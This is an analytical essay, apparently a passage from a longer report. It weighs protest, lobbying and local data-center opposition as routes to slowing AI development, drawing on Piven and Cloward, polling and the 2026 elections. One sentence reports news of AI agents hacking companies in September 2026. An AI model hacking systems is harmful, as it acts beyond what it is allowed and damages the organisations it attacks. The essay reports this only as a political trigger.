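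The aim is to let the movement grow quickly without turning into a general anti-AI campaign or attracting violent factions. The first danger is already visible. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, replying to da Rui and Fournes, estimated that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints against AI. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes a similar mix at a February 2026 march in London, which PauseAI organized with a new group called Pull the Plug. Some marchers were illustrators who objected to AI companies copying their work, others worried about data centers, and one musician preferred a licensing scheme to a ban. Da Rui and Fournes say that people who came because of present-day harms decided on their own to call for a pause during the closing assembly.

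A charter cannot protect the name completely, because PauseAI US is a separate body with its own leadership and approach. Da Rui and Fournes say that their post is not about that group. The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) lists a $200,000 grant for it, with Holly Elmore as its lead. Few outsiders will know that the two groups are separate, so each can damage the other's reputation.

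### What the organization displaces

Piven and Cloward would have objected that maintaining such an organization takes the place of disruption. They would have seen its charter and contact database as similar to the dues cards they criticized organizers for collecting during strikes.

The objection doesn't quite fit PauseAI, which never practiced disruption and so had none to give up. The more plausible worry is that PauseAI absorbs people who would otherwise have taken part in disruptive protest. Some of these people left, including Stop AI's founders and Michaël Trazzi, who told Transformer that a small, brief PauseAI protest had frustrated him before he began his hunger strike outside Google DeepMind. He thought people put pressure on a company "by coming every day, by actually being annoying." Nobody knows how many others felt the same way but stayed with PauseAI and sent emails.

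PauseAI also passes up a source of leverage that Piven and Cloward might have noticed. In *Theory of Change*, PauseAI points out that Nvidia designs nearly all the chips used to train AI, that TSMC manufactures them, and that TSMC depends on machines from ASML. If any of the three stopped, the whole industry would stop. Piven and Cloward would have asked whether their workers could withdraw their labor. PauseAI instead proposes to lobby the companies and the governments that have influence over them.

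The other half of the objection concerns dependence. Leaders of the unemployed came to depend on officials in the 1930s, and PauseAI depends on donors. When it was about two years old, PauseAI announced a grant from the Future of Life Institute and advertised four paid positions at the same time. Da Rui and Fournes say it has spent less than $600,000 since 2023. They warned that its money would run out in October 2026 and asked for $300,000 a year to keep it running, or about $1 million to carry out its plans.

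No one appears to have reported whether the money came. PauseAI held a march in London in late November, but this may mainly show that the British chapter was still active, since chapters are supposed to raise their own funds. Joseph Miller, who directs that chapter, put its costs at around £100,000 a year and said the global organization could cover them only until the end of June 2026.

A drawback of the model is that a group this short of money has to spend time courting funders, and some funders will prefer lawful marches to arrests.

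### Waiting for a window

PauseAI answers Piven and Cloward with an argument about timing. Da Rui and Fournes also expect the decisive moment to come from an event they cannot control. They conclude that the capacity to use such a moment "has to exist before the window opens," because a group cannot train organizers, set up chapters and win politicians' trust in the few weeks a crisis lasts.

AI safety activists had something like an opportunity in September 2026, when news spread of AI agents hacking companies. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Foot's *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (2026) reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's British campaign within days. Miller and one other person were the only participants in its first protest,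 in 2023.

Protest turnout has grown quickly, from a few dozen in London in the summer of 2025 to about 300 at the peak of the February 2026 march. Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day. Mills (2026) reports in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* that PauseAI drew around 1,000 people on November 21 to what it called its largest rally yet. But the Turkish state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, put the crowd in the hundreds in *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*. Two weeks later, Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug led hundreds more to Downing Street. Police had reported no arrests by mid-afternoon.

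The news brought in tens of thousands of sign-ups in September, as Piven and Cloward would have predicted, but even by the higher figure, PauseAI got only a small share of those recruits to march in November. Da Rui and Fournes had warned before the surge that newcomers were arriving faster than PauseAI could take them in, and they blamed a lack of money. They may be right, in which case PauseAI lacked the capacity to absorb the September recruits, and the episode was not a fair test of what a well-funded PauseAI could do.

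### The case for lobbyists

Lobbyists reason that a few hundred legislators and officials can pass a law, so talking to them may be quicker than organizing millions of voters. Da Rui and Fournes concede that governments reached earlier international moratoria, including the one on human cloning, without a strong constituency behind them, but argue that companies and states have much stronger incentives to continue with AI.

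ControlAI's British campaign offers the best evidence for lobbying. It began in December 2024 with no contacts in Parliament and has had about three full-time advisers. The advisers first asked lawmakers to sign a statement that recognized the danger and called for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes how they began arguing for a prohibition once lawmakers understood the issue better. By the spring of 2026, about 125 people from across the parties had signed the statement.

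Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, reports that the group had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 congressional offices in the United States by March. He says its work led to two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. One employee has handled the Canadian briefings largely alone. Ishual (2026), in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, says he has briefed more than 135 Canadian lawmakers since July 2025, nearly a third of the country's parliament. More than 40 now publicly support ControlAI's statement there.

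These results don't fit well with the idea of the legislator who agrees and does nothing. Well over a hundred British parliamentarians took a public position on extinction from AI before any large constituency had asked them to. But signing a statement is easy, and fewer parliamentarians seem to support more demanding requests. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the ban, and that the government called it the wrong approach. Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, meaning it comes from an individual MP rather than the government. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law because they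 get so little parliamentary time.

### Can a movement change its demands?

The writer Anton Leicht thinks that a popular movement would make the lobbyists' work harder. He argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) that nobody yet knows which AI policies will turn out to be useful, because the technology keeps changing. A small circle of experts can drop a proposal when the facts change, but people in a movement commit themselves to a specific demand and measure success by it, so changing course feels like betrayal and tends to split them. His examples of demands that had already become unworkable are a pause at the level of GPT-4 and a training limit of 10²⁵ operations, which is also Stop AI's first limit.

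He adds that road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether deaths were falling. Extinction risk has no such visible measure, so members would struggle to tell whether a new demand was an improvement. Simpler causes, such as hostility to big technology companies, could take over the movement.

Da Rui and Fournes accept part of this. They agree that a movement cannot rally behind "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options." They chose the pause because they think it buys time most directly and is simple enough to organize around. They say they would give it up for a better instrument, and that the constituency would help any serious safety policy. Experts could write the technical thresholds into a treaty, and a demand this general could outlast changes to them. The reply is less convincing if the best available policy turns out not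 to be a pause. PauseAI's leaders might switch, but members who joined to win a pause might not follow them.

Leicht accepts that public opinion can matter. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a federal bill, and he credits popular opposition that figures such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn had channeled. He thinks this opposition worked because senators believed it was genuine. PauseAI claims some of the credit because its volunteers had contacted their senators. Leicht replies that PauseAI's part was tiny compared with Bannon's, and that this is why the ban's supporters could not dismiss the opposition as the work of funded activists.

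He also worries about the radical flank effect, the help or harm that a movement's radical groups do to its moderate ones. He writes that radicals can help moderates if politicians can clearly tell them apart, but he doubts that politicians could do so in AI safety, where the same donors are likely to pay for both. He instead recommends narrow groups that speak for a particular set of people, such as Encode, a youth organization that has worked on laws about child sexual abuse material.

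### SB 1047 and the record since

Some advocates of a movement respond by pointing to California's Senate Bill 1047. The 2024 bill covered only very large or costly models and would have required their developers to disclose safety protocols, undergo annual outside audits, protect whistleblowers and be able to shut a model down in an emergency. Leading AI companies still fought it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. These advocates argue that the bill's supporters gained nothing by being moderate. If companies will fight even a light rule, they say, activists may as well ask for what they think is necessary and work to make it politically possible.

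One veto is weak evidence for that conclusion, particularly since both houses of the legislature had already passed the bill. In September 2025 Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but leaves out the earlier bill's mandatory audits and shutdown requirement. Lobbyists can cite the new law as evidence that persistence works, though their critics can point to the provisions they had to give up.

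Earlier gains were larger but did not all last. Transformer credits the inside game with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the testing and transparency rules in the European Union's AI Act, and Britain's AI Security Institute, which hired technical staff from leading companies to test their models. President Trump rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its law. Da Rui and Fournes would say that a government can undo such measures at little political risk when no organized voters defend them. Still, the British institute has survived without a mass movement behind it.

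The requests went further in 2026. ControlAI advised on an amendment that would let the British government order data centers to shut down in an AI emergency, and more than ten MPs support it. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that members of both American parties had introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that by September both countries had bills to ban superintelligent AI.

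American advocates have also turned to campaign money, which can give politicians a reason to act without anyone having to join a movement. In 2025, Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million from technology investors, set out to defeat candidates who favored regulating AI. Less than three weeks before the November 2026 elections, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Leading the Future had received no new donations in the previous quarter and that funds backing AI safety had become a major force. They also reported that voters wanted AI regulation, so the safety funds benefited from public support that they had not created alone.

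## Where the positions part, and what the evidence shows

The dispute over tactics stems from disagreements about what AI companies depend on, how the public reacts to disruption, and whether politicians have begun to fear losing votes over AI. Much of the recent evidence comes from American disputes over data centers, which house the computers that companies use to train and run AI. Residents who oppose these centers mostly talk about water, electricity bills and secrecy rather than human extinction.

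### Whose cooperation do AI companies need?

Piven and Cloward judged a protest by whether the protesters withhold something crucial, whether the people they hurt have anything to concede, and whether the protesters can protect themselves from reprisal. They never applied these tests to AI companies, so the comparison that follows extends their theory.

When protesters chain the doors of OpenAI's office, its staff can work elsewhere for the day, and the protesters have no work of their own to withhold. OpenAI has something to concede, but Stop AI is asking it to give up its main business, which is worth far more than a morning of lost work. The protesters also have little protection, since police can clear a doorway within hours and the case against Stop AI's members ended with a jail sentence.

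A town where a developer wants to build a data center is in a stronger position. The developer usually needs a rezoning or a permit, and the town can lawfully refuse. Residents risk little by packing a hearing, and the officials who decide will face them at the next election. But another town may approve the project. In Northeastern University's *The Rising Cost of Data Center Pushback*, Professor Aldrich observes that developers who meet organized resistance "don't stop building: They relocate." A single refusal therefore does little to hinder the industry, and refusals seriously constrain it only when good sites grow scarce.

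How close the United States is to that point depends on whose count one uses. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) lists at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March, roughly as much as in all of 2025. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that Data Center Watch's count fell to 45 projects, worth $68 billion, in the second quarter. Both totals include delays, so some of these projects may still go ahead.

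Johnson (2026), in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, reports that the climate company Relae, formerly Carbon Direct, counted 16 data center projects that opposition stopped in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier. Relae valued them at $64 billion, but Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) puts cancellations in the same quarter at about $130 billion. Heatmap thinks its own figure is too low because only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned investment. It also found that about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were canceled.

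Heatmap compares its total for the year with the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies expected to spend on data centers and AI in 2026. The two numbers are not directly comparable, since a project's announced cost may cover several years of construction. In May, Fortune (2026) estimated that blocked projects equaled 8 to 20 percent of one year's capital spending, which the companies could absorb, and reported that Moody's considered chip shortages the more pressing problem. Still, Microsoft warned investors in a securities filing about "community opposition, local moratoriums, and hyper-local dissent," Fortune (2026) reported in January.

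Aldrich's point also loses some force as restrictions spread. By August more than 100 local governments had banned or restricted data centers, and New York had become the first state to impose a moratorium, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* describes governments acting before any developer has proposed a project. A company barred from one county can try the next, but statewide moratoriums leave it fewer choices unless it goes abroad.

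The opponents have won almost entirely through ordinary local politics. Gutierrez (2026), in *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers*, examined 46 projects that opposition had stopped or stalled between January 2024 and May 2026. In 20 of them the developer withdrew before officials voted, usually because of political pressure from residents. Officials formally refused seven. Another 14 had stalled because of moratoriums, court orders, unresolved zoning disputes or the defeat of officials who supported them. In Relae's later count of 16 projects, reported in McLaren (2026), *Data center cancellations double*, local governments stopped 11 directly, through seven formal denials and four zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

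Some of these campaigns had very little organization. In Monroe County, Georgia, opponents relied on a Facebook group, yard signs, a newspaper column and meetings at a restaurant. Several hundred people attended a county meeting in August 2025, and the commissioners voted 5–0 to reject a project worth about $6 billion. In San Marcos, Texas, established environmental groups led a longer fight and also won. Gutierrez's cases show that residents can beat a large developer without a formal organization, at least when the decision is local and imminent. They cannot show whether loose or organized opposition succeeds more often, because he studied only projects that ran into trouble.

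Piven and Cloward would probably have recognized interdependent power here, since developers need approval that residents can press officials to withhold. They would have found much less of the defiance they wrote about. They studied people for whom the normal channels did not work, whereas the communities in Gutierrez's study are close to the national average in income and race. Only two of the 46 sites were in areas that passed the Environmental Protection Agency's threshold for a high concentration of low-income residents. The data center disputes are good evidence that companies respond to people they depend on, but they provide hardly any evidence that breaking the law works.

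They are also an awkward model for a pause, because a data center developer can offer a town quieter fans, a limit on water use or a payment toward the electricity grid without slowing the development of AI. Social Security similarly satisfied the Townsend Movement's sympathizers but left out its members.

AI companies depend more directly on their own employees. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board brought him back. He returned within days. Few groups of workers have had so much leverage, but they used it to restore a chief executive, and many of them held shares whose value depended on the company's success. In 2018, Google's staff came closer to what safety campaigners want. Thousands signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyze drone footage for the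 Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew it. But Google gave up only one contract to keep its engineers, and a pause would cost both the company and the engineers far more.

Employees who worry about AI now have other ways to act. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) describes the Guardrails Alliance, in which rank-and-file employees of the leading AI companies collect small donations to support stronger oversight. This is campaign finance, and it can succeed without anyone at the companies stopping work. A researcher who resigns alone, as Jacob Coxon did from Anthropic, withdraws some labor, but the company can usually replace one person.

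Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments and companies have served human interests partly because they needed human labor, and that AI could remove that need. In Piven and Cloward's terms, workers replaced by AI would be in the position of the unemployed in the 1930s, who could not strike because they had no jobs. Sterri and Skjelbred hope to use the anger of displaced workers, but by the time those workers are angry, they will have lost much of their ability to strike. Walkouts at AI companies will also become less disruptive as AI systems take over more of the research, so if employees there have leverage, they would do better to use it early.

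To measure how much leverage the towns have, researchers would need more than counts of cancelled projects. They would have to follow each developer to its next site and compare the computing capacity that companies added with what they had planned. If the two are nearly equal, Aldrich is right and local refusals mostly move projects elsewhere. Answering the question about staff would require an organized refusal to work on a particular system for safety reasons, and the OpenAI revolt is a poor substitute for one.

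### Does disruption win support or lose it?

Alistair and other supporters of direct action expect disruption to make people think about a danger they had ignored. Experiments suggest that people often turn against the protesters instead. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments that varied how extreme a protest was. The extreme versions included blocking a highway and vandalizing property, and the causes ranged from animal rights to opposition to abortion. In all six, participants supported the movement less when its protest was more extreme. In five, they also became less favorable to the cause. Participants tended to see the extreme acts as immoral and identified less with the protesters, largely regardless of their prior views on the issue.

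A radical group can nevertheless help moderate groups in the same movement. *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested the radical flank effect in two online experiments, one about animal rights and the other about climate, with 2,772 participants in total. Participants supported a moderate group more when they read about another group in its movement that used radical tactics, because the moderates looked more reasonable. Radical demands did not have this effect when the tactics were mild. If the result carried over to AI, Stop AI's blockades might help PauseAI, but its proposal to destroy every model at the level of GPT-4 would not.

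This finding does not refute Leicht's doubt that politicians could tell radicals from moderates, because the researchers had introduced the two groups separately and described each one. A legislator who knows only that "AI protesters" chained a door has no second group to compare them with.

Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) found some evidence outside the laboratory. In *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*, they surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway, in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent, with a larger rise among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The change is small, and other causes are difficult to rule out without a comparison group. None of these three studies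 concerned AI. Their participants were already familiar with climate change, and a blockade may affect opinion more, in either direction, when it is the first thing someone hears about a cause.

Some scholars of the climate movement think researchers in this area are asking the wrong question. They point to the 1963 civil rights campaign in Birmingham, Alabama, which won the desegregation of downtown stores. They give most of the credit to the money that merchants were losing. The more familiar account is that pictures of police dogs and fire hoses moved northern opinion and forced President Kennedy to act.

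The campaign's organizers had learned from a failure in Albany, Georgia, where they had marched on city hall. King concluded that they should have gone to the stores, because "the political power structure listens to the economic power structure." In Birmingham, black shoppers boycotted downtown businesses while sit-ins and marches kept white shoppers away, and some stores lost as much as half their sales. After five weeks the city's leading businessmen negotiated a settlement and made the politicians accept it. Sidney Smyer, the real estate owner who led them, remained a segregationist and called the settlement "a dollar-and-cents thing."

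Shortly before the Civil Rights Act passed in 1964, 74 percent of Americans thought mass demonstrations were more likely to hurt the cause of racial equality than help it. This is strong evidence that a movement can win with unpopular tactics, but weaker evidence that public opinion doesn't matter, because most Americans supported the civil rights bill itself.

Birmingham also fits Piven and Cloward's theory only partly. Black shoppers withheld spending that the stores needed, as the theory recommends. But Kennedy expected his civil rights bill to lose the Democrats votes, and on this reading he acted because he feared that disorder would spread to other cities. Piven and Cloward gave more weight to the split in the Democratic coalition. The boycott also depended on years of organizing by Fred Shuttlesworth, a local minister who had founded a civil rights organization in 1956.

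Protesters who wanted to copy Birmingham would need to find an equivalent of the city's merchants: people who lose money when protest continues and who can influence an AI company. Investors and large corporate customers are the obvious candidates. The November protests at the Nasdaq and at Anthropic's doors came close to targeting investors, but they didn't stop the shares from trading. The Birmingham boycott worked because thousands of people stopped buying for weeks, and no AI protest has yet had a comparable effect on a company's sales.

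An experiment could settle the narrower question about opinion fairly cheaply. Researchers could show each participant real coverage of a blockade, a PauseAI march or something unrelated, then ask separately for their views on a pause, PauseAI and Stop AI. Repeating the questions a few months later would show whether any effect lasts. People who take the economic view of Birmingham would give the answer little weight and would want to know how much a protest had cost the company.

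### Has AI begun to divide voters?

Piven and Cloward argue that even damaging disruption wins little unless leaders fear losing part of their coalition. The American elections of November 2026 offer the best test so far. Democrats won control of Congress, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, partly credits voters' anger about data centers. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took a hard line on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all long held by Republicans. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that the side opposed to development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers.

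It is much less clear that the issue changed how people voted for candidates. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said on a panel covered by Mills that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 percent. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that more than half of voters called data centers a major factor. Both can be true, because a voter may care about data centers and still care more about prices. The more telling result is that most Republicans in the CBS exit polls opposed a data center in their own area but still voted Republican.

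Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) makes the opposite case. It counted 15 House Republicans as defeated the morning after the election and rated the records of 13 as favorable to AI. The count means little without the same figure for Republicans who kept their seats in similar districts. Voters also had other reasons to punish the party, including the cost of living and their opinion of President Trump. The clearest case is South Carolina, where Annie Andrews unseated a Republican senator whom her advertisements had called "Data Center Darline."

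For Piven and Cloward, a split within a party matters more than a conflict between parties, because a leader can ignore people who would never have voted for him. Data centers split Republicans. In December 2025, 47 percent of Republican-leaning voters supported building one locally. By April, between 53 and 55 percent of Republicans were opposed, according to Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025*, although about half still supported construction nationally. About three quarters of Democrats opposed local construction. Other polls show less opposition. In a July survey reported in Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*, only 33 percent of Trump's 2024 voters opposed a data center within three miles of their home. Republican members of Congress lean toward the industry on this issue, according to Newsweek's ratings, so many of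 them disagree with a large part of their base.

Politicians have behaved as if they were worried. Brookings cites a Washington Post analysis which found that candidates' posts about data centers went from mostly positive to clearly negative between 2024 and 2026, with Republicans ending up more negative than Democrats. PBS News reported that the committee that runs Republican Senate campaigns called data centers a sleeper issue for the whole election. Governors Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, both grew more skeptical of data centers as the vote approached. Abbott lost and Shapiro won. This behavior is better evidence of electoral instability than the results are, because the theory depends on what leaders fear, and it can be observed before leaders make concessions.

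These politicians fear a revolt over electricity bills and land, which may not extend to support for a pause. Brookings describes the data center as a proxy for wider anxiety about AI. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told the same panel as Buchanan that voters were angry because "the world was spinning faster" and slipping out of their control. If he is right, cheaper electricity will not calm them, and PauseAI has a large potential constituency. If the anger is mostly about bills and water, a few concessions could end it while AI development continues at the same speed. The next two years should help show which explanation is right, because some towns and states will win lower bills or stricter siting rules. Pollsters can then check whether voters there still want limits on AI itself, and whether any would abandon their party to get them.

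European protests against genetically modified crops show how quickly the politics of a technology can change. Activists had questioned the crops since the 1980s, when the public hardly knew what they were. The mad cow crisis of 1996 and the news of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997 had little to do with modified crops, but between 1996 and 1999 opposition to the crops rose from 46 to 65 percent in France and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain. Supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their products. In June 1999 five governments refused to approve any new crops, which created a de facto moratorium across the European Union. The campaigners were often few, but they had the support of Green parties in government, and individual countries could act without waiting for the rest. This history gives some support to PauseAI's claim that a movement must exist before its opportunity comes.

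The obvious objection is that far more money is at stake in AI. Worldwide sales of genetically modified seed came to about $2.3 billion in 1999, a tiny fraction of what technology companies now spend on AI in a year. European shoppers also gave up very little when the supermarkets acted, while many people use AI every day and would notice losing it. Nor did governments see modified crops as a race against a rival power, the way many American politicians see AI as a race against China. American towns and states do have something like the independence that European countries had, which is why the data center campaigns have got this far. But Europe's moratorium applied only in Europe. By 2018, European farmers grew modified crops on less than 100,000 hectares, while farmers in the United States grew them on more than 70 million.
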